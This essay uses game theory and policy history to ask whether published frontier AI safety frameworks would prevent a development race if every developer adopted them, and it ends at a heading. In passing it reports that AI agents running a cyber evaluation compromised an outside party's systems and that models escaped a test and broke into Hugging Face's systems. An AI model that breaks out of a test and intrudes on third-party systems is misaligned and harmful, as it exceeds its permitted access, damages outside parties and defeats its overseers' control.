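# Would published frontier safety frameworks avert a race if every developer adopted them?

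## What safety frameworks are and what makes a race

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which model capabilities would call for extra safeguards, and when it would delay or stop work until those safeguards are ready. A developer here is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google has a Frontier Safety Framework, and several other large developers have similar documents.

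The frameworks cover a few extreme dangers and leave everyday harms to other policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, sees agreement forming on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves.

How much a developer loses by waiting for safeguards depends on what its rivals do. It may lose customers, staff and influence over how the technology turns out if they press on, but nobody loses ground if everyone waits. The promises in a safety framework are therefore strategic moves, among other things, which raises the question of what would happen if every developer made and kept them. Developers might show restraint, which means delaying training or release until safeguards are adequate. Or they might keep racing, which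 means advancing capabilities as fast as possible without waiting for adequate safeguards.

### An if-then commitment at work

Frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. People who disagree about the pace of AI can accept the same commitment, because it requires little beyond some testing if dangerous capabilities are decades away and provides a plan if they arrive next year.

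OpenAI's commitment on cyberattacks is a good example because it has already come into force once. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. At that point OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group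 makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

The trigger, meaning the event or finding that brings a clause into force, came on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evaluation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that version, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws it had discovered. In expert-led tests, it also escaped a hardened browser's protections and found a route from an ordinary user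 account to full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI designated Astra Critical on September 1. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It trained Astra to refuse more attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks (91.5% in its tests, compared with 59% for Sol), added monitors that can stop unauthorized actions, and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. It then judged the remaining risk low enough for release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first finding.

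It is hard to tell how much of the delay the framework caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run, but it attributes the slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and an incident in which AI agents running a cyber evaluation had compromised an outside party's systems. Still, the episode has all the parts of an if-then commitment: a capability threshold, an evaluation, a required set of safeguards, and a delay while those safeguards were missing.

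Frameworks also don't limit how quickly a developer can improve a model that stays below their thresholds. If Astra had stayed below every threshold, OpenAI's commitments would have given the company no reason to slow down, however quickly the model was improving.

### How the frameworks spread

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, dates the idea to early 2023. Anthropic published its policy that September, and OpenAI published its first version late that year. Google DeepMind had one by mid-2024. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish frameworks of their own, and four more signed later.

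Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in eight, and conditions for halting development in seven. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signers that had published no framework, including Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

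Publishing a safety framework began as a voluntary practice and is now partly a legal duty. Since January 1, 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish one. The law applies to developers that have trained, or are training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The National Law Review adds that they must review the framework at least annually and update it within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic cited the law's flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures as one reason for endorsing it. OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices line up with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, and kept the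 Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developers, had none, and the institute told Mistral to publish one as well. Universal adoption, in which every relevant developer has a framework in force and follows it, is therefore still hypothetical.

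The documents also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, five of them from 2026. The 2026 rewrite withdrew earlier commitments to pause. Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) reported in September that Google had added a lower tier of capabilities that it tracks before a model reaches its main thresholds. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were nearing or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

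### When racing always pays

Three terms from game theory help analyze what such promises achieve when rivals make them too. A strategy is a player's full plan of action, including how it will respond to what others do. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

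Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both developers hold back, each gets 4, since both have safer systems and neither loses ground. If both race, each gets 2, because the danger is greater and neither gains a lead. If only one races, it gets 5 for taking the lead and the other gets 0.

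There is some evidence that restraint takes time and resources. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The Frontier Model Forum says fixed safety standards "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards".

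If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and it leaves each developer with 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and developers can end up in it without being reckless or misinformed. Assuring A that B will restrain doesn't help, because A would still do better by racing.

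### When restraint pays if the rival restrains too

Giving the lone racer a payoff of 5 assumes that it keeps its lead and escapes most of the damage if its system goes wrong. That is questionable for the dangers that frameworks address, because a catastrophe caused by a developer's model would harm the developer too. Suppose that racing alone carries a one-in-five chance of a disaster that would reduce the racer's payoff by 10. Its expected payoff then drops by 2, from 5 to 3.

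| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by restraining if B restrains (4 against 3), but still does better by racing if B races (2 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag together but either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts the other's patience goes for the hare.

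Restraint is A's better choice only if A thinks the probability that B will restrain, *p*, is above 2/3. Restraining gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, since it gets 4 if B restrains and nothing otherwise. Racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, which is less than 4*p* only when *p* is above 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival is 50% likely to restrain should race, because it can expect 2.5 from racing and 2 from restraint. At 80%, restraint is better, with an expected payoff of 3.2 compared with 2.8 for racing.

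The threshold is above one half because a developer gives up 2 points by restraining when its rival races, but only 1 point by racing when its rival restrains.

If a lone racer risks disaster, two racers surely do too, so the payoff for mutual racing should arguably fall as well, though the 2 may already include that risk. If it doesn't, and the true payoff is 1, the threshold drops to one half and restraint becomes easier to sustain. The exact threshold matters less than the change in the kind of game, which happens once the lone racer's expected loss exceeds 1 and its payoff falls below the 4 it would get from mutual restraint.

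There are more than two real developers, and they choose among many speeds and choose again every few months. The two tables still show two different problems. In the assurance game, a framework can help just by being believable, because a public promise that rivals trust may raise their confidence above 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, belief is not enough, and something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for breaking the promise or a loss of customers. Which game developers are in depends partly on how much of the danger they think would fall on themselves, and their leaders may disagree about that.

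### What "every developer adopts" could mean

Universal adoption has two readings. All developers might copy one text, or each might keep its own.

If every developer adopted the same framework, they would all have the same thresholds and owe the same response when a model crosses one. The result would depend on how these identical commitments interact. This matters most for clauses that mention rivals, because each developer's duty then depends on what the same clause requires of the others.

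When each developer writes its own framework, all of them can keep their promises and still behave very differently. In March 2025, by METR's count, OpenAI's framework covered cyberattacks, while Anthropic's thresholds covered only weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. The same hacking ability in a model could have stopped development at OpenAI without crossing any threshold at Anthropic. Amazon's and xAI's policies had no conditions for halting development. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI still had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to its deployment decisions. In the terms of the tables, one developer could restrain and receive 0 while its rival raced, without either breaking a promise.

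On either reading, adoption means only that the text is in force. Compliance means that the developer does what the text requires, which outsiders can find hard to check when, as with Astra, the developer itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The arrangement is stable if no developer would gain by abandoning its promise while the others kept theirs. If A and B both adopt a framework that requires restraint and comply with it, each gets a payoff of 4 in either game. In the assurance game, this is stable because a developer that defected alone would get only 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector would get 5, so each developer has a continuing incentive to defect.

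A developer can abandon its safety commitments without breaking a promise, because all twelve policies that METR compared in 2025 allowed for revision. If a developer finds restraint too great a disadvantage, it can rewrite its policy and comply with the new version. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", and that some of them cited their competitors' actions.

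## Promises to stop whatever rivals do

In the simplest if-then commitment, a developer promises to stop if it lacks the required safeguards, whatever its rivals do. METR separates promises to halt deployment from promises to halt development. The difference matters in a race because a developer that has promised only to halt deployment can keep training stronger models and using them inside the company.

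If every developer promised to halt development and kept its word, they would all hold back, more or less by definition. Suppose developers A and B have the same threshold. A reaches it in March, but its safeguards won't be ready until September, so it waits six months. B reaches it in May and also stops, without needing to know what A is doing. If B finishes its safeguards in August, it moves ahead of A, but only because it did the safety work faster. The two could still race to the threshold, but after that the winner would be whichever finished its safeguards first.

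### The most lenient judge sets the pace

Each developer decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, and even honest developers will sometimes get this wrong. Suppose five of them have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it can continue. The chance that at least one continues is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twelve developers it is about 72%. The developer that made the most lenient judgment would then lead with an unsafe model, though none of them had broken a promise. In practice, developers use similar tests, so they would be more likely to make the same mistake together than this calculation assumes, and less likely to make one alone.

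Vague thresholds leave more room for leniency. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that eight of twelve developers had few or no numerical thresholds and tended to use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much that was. No developer gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

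Developers also have a financial reason to judge their own models leniently. Once a developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it must pay for the safeguards or stop, so a stricter promise gives it a stronger reason to find that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. It isn't always clear who inside the company could resist that pressure. For example, the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

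### How firm the written promises are

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, produced the most detailed scoring of these promises in December 2025. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% on one it fully meets. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

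One criterion is whether the developer has a clear policy of pausing development until it has the required safeguards. Four of the twelve developers scored 50% on it, and the other eight scored 25% or below.

| Developer scoring 50% | Its commitment | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To halt further development at its Critical threshold | Nothing on withdrawing models already in use |
| Anthropic | To pause training of more capable models | Softer wording for models already deployed |
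| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | Covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system | Leaves the decision to xAI |

The scale is evidently coarse, since xAI's "may" earned the same score as OpenAI's promise to halt. Meta's commitment isn't fully unconditional either, because a model can't uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model already makes it possible. Stelling and colleagues graded only what the documents contain, so a developer could score well with thresholds set too high to catch anything, or score badly and still be careful in practice.

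Newer grades don't assess the halting commitments separately. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's frameworks a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. Seven reviewers assigned the grades from evidence collected up to June 3, using categories that SaferAI had developed. One reviewer found that in all the developers' policies, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". If that is right, almost no unconditional promises were left by mid-2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason for some caution about the letter grades, though anyone can check the changes in the policies' wording.

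### Promises that developers can rewrite

Two developers revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its commitments and dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft. It published the new version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds for automated AI research as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, over the 2020–2024 rate of progress. In the next version, it replaced the 2020–2024 rate with "historical rates" and removed the example.

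Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had fixed a badly designed threshold or dropped an inconvenient one. Some revision is reasonable, since nobody knew in 2023 what the right thresholds for a 2026 model would be. But if developers may revise their promises just as they become hard to keep, they could still end up racing even if every developer adopted a framework and fully complied with it.

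A developer gains by being the only one to use that freedom in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, if B will stop whatever A does, A can race without worrying that B will respond by racing too, which would leave A with only 2. A later section covers which game better describes profit-seeking companies. In both games, a developer that keeps an unconditional promise while its rival races gets 0, which is essentially the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own promise.

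### How Anthropic dropped its pause

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which required stronger protections for more capable models. If a model was about to reach the next level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause.

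On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 without that commitment. Williams and Freund describe the change in detail in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research organization. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections whatever its competitors did. Some of the more demanding measures it had planned for future models, including security that could stop a state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic would now adopt stronger measures only if other companies did or if it had a clear lead.

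Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It promised instead to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it described as non-binding.

Anthropic mainly argued that developers face a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all of them do, so one company can't keep it low by stopping alone. While that company waits, less responsible developers can take the lead, and it loses its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Anthropic also said that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the highest level of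 security, which went beyond what Anthropic had planned, wasn't currently possible.

Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. Some said employees had told them the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to back out, and that people had made career decisions on that understanding. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the commitment to stop. They argued that Anthropic had never really been committed if it could drop the commitment whenever its leaders thought stopping was a bad idea.

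Defenders replied that the promise had never been unconditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version had a much broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky had recommended such escape clauses in the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. But he said he had always expected early policies to change fundamentally, and that his hopes for them had depended on regulation, which had not won enough political support.

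The defenders are right about the text, but the footnote doesn't fully answer the charge. To use it, Anthropic would have had to identify a rival that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and it had said it would then press the US government to act. Anthropic instead removed the pause by rewriting the policy, which required neither step.

Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they considered the best option. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but still thought something was lost, because a pause would have been a credible warning and a report admitting to unacceptable risk won't have the same effect.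 They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers went further, saying that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That probably gives Anthropic too much of the blame. In April 2025, OpenAI had already allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind also changed its wording on competitors before Anthropic's rewrite.

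### Whether the argument would survive universal adoption

Anthropic's main argument assumes that its rivals would keep going. In the payoff tables, that means preferring the 2 from racing alongside a rival to the 0 from restraining alone. If every developer had made the same promise and was keeping it, Anthropic would be comparing the 4 from joint restraint with the payoff from leaving. In the assurance game that payoff is only 3, so the argument fails. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 5, so Anthropic would still have a reason to leave, but a much less sympathetic one. It would be overtaking companies that had stopped, so it could no longer say that less careful companies were about to overtake it.

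Doubt about whether rivals would comply could still make racing the better choice. In the two-player assurance game, restraint was better only if the rival had more than a 2/3 chance of showing restraint. Suppose that Anthropic has four rivals and that a single racer would leave everyone who showed restraint with a payoff of 0. If each rival is 90% likely to keep its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just below the 2/3 threshold, so Anthropic should race even though it trusts each rival. If it were 95% confident in each, the chance would be 81% and restraint would be the better choice.

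Rivals' written promises evidently didn't give Anthropic enough confidence to keep its own. Seven of the twelve developers in METR's March 2025 comparison had conditions for halting development, and OpenAI's promise to halt was in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise. But those promises were weaker than the one at the start of this section, and several companies had published no framework. Nobody has yet seen how developers would behave if all their rivals had made firm, unconditional promises.

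Some evidence suggests that the companies object mainly to stopping alone. In the first half of 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered to stop first, but the Future of Life Institute reports that both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms.

Anthropic's other reasons have little to do with its rivals. Even if every competitor had the same policy, a developer would be tempted to judge its model to be just below the threshold. And if nobody knows how to build the required safeguards, a universal stop would have no clear end. Every developer would then have the same reason to amend its promise, perhaps at the same time.

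### What the law adds

California's SB 53 makes a framework partly enforceable. A large developer must publish its framework and then "implement" and "comply with" it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If it breaks its own framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A developer that has stopped work to honor its own promise can't use this provision to sue a rival that kept going.

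Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face the penalty, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. Still, the penalty alone is unlikely to cancel the gain from racing while others hold back, if that gain is anything like the one in the prisoner's dilemma.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to promise to stop. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company, but it chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. If its framework includes a promise to stop, the developer must keep that promise for as long as it remains in the text. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because a statement that the company "may" stop is harder to breach.

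The developer can still rewrite its framework without the state's approval. After a "material modification", which the law doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025), it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a plain reading, a company could change its framework, act on the change and publish its justification afterwards. Thirty days is a long time in this industry. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first finding that the model might be at its Critical level. Requiring a justification does at least address the complaint about xAI's and Google DeepMind's unexplained edits. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

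The law may not cover the documents that contain the strongest promises. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its legal obligations, two months before it removed the pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has also divided its commitments between two documents. If only the compliance document counts as the legal framework, a company can keep its strongest promises in another document that the Attorney General can't enforce.

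An early dispute showed how little SB 53 demands. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the allegation was especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it "as needed", as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

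New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that also cover safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's code of practice goes further than California's law in one respect. Developers that sign it agree to set clear, measurable limits on acceptable risk and to base development and release decisions on them, although they still choose the limits themselves.

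In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the request came after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer that intends to keep its own promises has an interest in a law that makes its rivals keep theirs.

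## Clauses that let a developer loosen when a rival does

OpenAI promises to halt at its Critical threshold, but since April 2025 its Preparedness Framework has allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival has a similarly dangerous system with weaker safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Anthropic had a comparable exception in a footnote until it rewrote its policy in 2026.

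### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the clause, describes the trigger as a rival releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework itself is broader and refers to a rival that develops or releases such a system, so a model that a rival has built but not released could also count. The system must have High or Critical capability in one of the three areas OpenAI tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). OpenAI can then loosen its safeguards only in that area, so a rival's weak protection against bioweapons would not justify weaker protection against hacking.

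OpenAI must also meet four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has such a system without comparable safeguards.
2. It judges that loosening would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is there "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". If the rival improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to improve its own too, but only by enough to stay ahead. It would not have to return to its original level.

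OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. It doesn't say what evidence would confirm the state of a rival's safeguards, how large an increase in risk would count as meaningful, or how far ahead of the rival it must stay. The clause also appears to cover the promise to halt, so if a rival already had a poorly protected Critical system, OpenAI could lower the standard for its own safeguards instead of stopping.

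Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, to which the four conditions don't apply. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. If a high baseline made OpenAI's contribution to the risk look small, the group could call weaker safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce an adjustment.

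The clause may not survive the rewrite that OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026. OpenAI didn't mention it in the announcement, and the reasons for the rewrite that Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* didn't concern rivals' safeguards. When OpenAI cleared Astra, its first Critical model, for release, it still linked to the April 2025 version, so the clause was in force. OpenAI didn't claim an adjustment under it and had not yet said whether the replacement framework would include such a clause. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's new training practices as still in progress.

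OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, has no loosening clause. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until further measures bring the risk down, with no exception for what rivals have released. It would still have to pass this test after loosening its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and its risk assessments can draw on market analyses and lessons from other deployed models, so rivals could still influence the result.

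### What happens when every developer has the clause

Suppose five developers all adopt OpenAI's clause, and their safeguards in one area all start at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more protection. None can point to a rival with weaker safeguards, so none may loosen, and all five stay at 90. This outcome is self-consistent, meaning that every developer does what its clauses require, given what the others do. It lasts only as long as no developer gives the others a reason to loosen.

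| What happens | Weakest safeguards the others can cite | How far the others may fall |
|---|---|---|
| All five stay at 90 | None below 90 | They stay at 90 |
| A company outside the group releases a system at 30 | 30 | Just above 30 |
| One of the five misjudges its safeguards and releases a system at 60 | 60 | Just above 60 |
| One of the five wrongly believes an outsider is at 40 and drops to 41 | 41 | Just above 41 |

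The fourth condition prevents any developer from loosening its safeguards below those of the weakest rival, but the least careful developer then determines how far the others may loosen theirs. In the last row, there was no dangerous outsider. One developer acted on its own false alarm and became the weak rival that the other four could cite. OpenAI's requirement to announce the change might help them spot the mistake, but it would also give them the confirmation they need to loosen their own safeguards.

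If developers measure safeguards accurately, two of them can't both keep weakening theirs just by citing each other, because each would have to be more protective than the other. The danger comes mainly from developers without a framework. If one of them, such as DeepSeek, released the weights of a High-capability model, anyone could run and modify it. The company could no longer enforce safeguards or withdraw the model, so every developer with the clause could cite that release indefinitely.

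The clause permits loosening but doesn't require it, so all five developers could choose to stay at 90. But in both payoff tables, a developer whose rival races does better by racing too, so the clause would permit loosening just when developers had the strongest reason to loosen.

### Partial matching and gradual decline

Developers might also respond to what their rivals do on average, with or without a formal clause. A simple version of this is a linear matching rule:

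own safeguard level = *a* + *b* × the others' average

Here *a* is the safeguard level a developer would keep if its rivals had no safeguards, and *b* is how much it adds for each point in its rivals' average. If all developers follow the same rule and settle at a common level *s*, then *s* = *a* + *bs*. If *b* is below 1, this gives *s* = *a*/(1 − *b*).

With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.8, the developers settle at 10/0.2, or 50, wherever they start. If they start at 90, they move to 82 in the first round, then to 75.6 and 70.5, and after ten rounds they are at about 54. No developer cuts by more than 8 points in any round.

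The level of safeguards that a developer keeps regardless of its rivals, *a*, has a large effect on the final level. Raising *a* from 10 to 15 raises the final level from 50 to 75. If *a* is zero, safeguards eventually decline to nothing for any *b* below 1. Anthropic's promise to maintain its existing protections whatever competitors do is a real example of *a*. OpenAI's clause has no such fixed minimum.

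One outsider does less damage under this rule than under OpenAI's clause, but it still halves the others' safeguards. Suppose one of the five developers has no safeguards and never adds any, while the other four follow the rule. Each of the four has three rivals at *s* and one at 0, so *s* = 10 + 0.8 × (3*s*/4), which gives 25. Under OpenAI's clause, the four could have cut their safeguards almost to 0 if they judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

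In experiments, people often match one another's behavior only partly. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A student got 1 point for each token kept, while each token put into a common project gave all four members 0.4 points. Each student would finish with 32 points if everyone contributed everything, and 20 if nobody contributed. But a student lost 0.6 points on each token contributed, so each would earn the most by giving nothing, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

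The students chose a contribution and also filled in a table showing what they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. The table counted for one randomly chosen member of each group, so the answers could cost real money. Half the students gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others gave, and 14% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them. The average contribution rose by less than what the others gave, and even the students who matched tended to give slightly less than the others.

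Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, tested how these preferences affect contributions over time. They had 140 students fill in the same kind of table and also play ten rounds in groups redrawn at random each round. This time 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% gave nothing whatever the others gave. Contributions declined over the ten rounds. Simulations based on the students' tables showed that partial matching could produce a decline even without free riders.

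Unlike students who play strangers for small sums, AI developers face the same few rivals for years and can build reputations, which might make cooperation last longer. OpenAI's clause also requires a developer to do slightly more than its rival, whereas the students tended to do slightly less. If developers could measure safeguards accurately, that requirement would prevent this kind of decline.

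But a developer that overrates its own safeguards could end up less safe than its rival while trying to be safer. Suppose each developer aims to be 1 point safer than its rival but overrates itself by 5 points. If the rival is at 60, the developer aims for 61 and reaches 56. The rival can then cite that 56, aim for 57 and reach 52. Safety drops by 4 points at each step, while each developer believes it is the more careful of the two.

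### Marginal-risk clauses

OpenAI's second condition, that loosening must not meaningfully increase overall risk, tests marginal risk, meaning the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measured their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively over time. How serious the problem is depends on what a clause allows a developer to do after the comparison.

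Meta's 2025 promise to stop work only on models that would "uniquely enable" a threat was among the most permissive of these clauses. Suppose five developers used this test and were all about to release the first model that could enable a certain attack. Each would have to stop while no such model was available, but once one of them released its model, the other four could go ahead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets no threshold for marginal risk. It requires extra explanation and approval when the company finds that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and wants to proceed partly because its own share of that risk is relatively low. Anthropic must then explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing.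 It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when it considers its own contribution small.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these risk reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. This makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use casually. However, the reports are periodic and aren't tied to individual releases, so approval could come after a model is already in use. The policy also sets no limit on how much risk the board and the trust may accept.

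The European Union's code of practice has a safer clause, which lets a developer do less assessment and reporting for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer must know enough about the reference model and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable, so a rival's unsafe release doesn't by itself lower the standard. OpenAI uses this comparison in its Frontier Governance Framework as one reason not to update a model's safety report. A mistaken comparison could still leave a dangerous model underexamined.

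### When refusing alone prevents little harm

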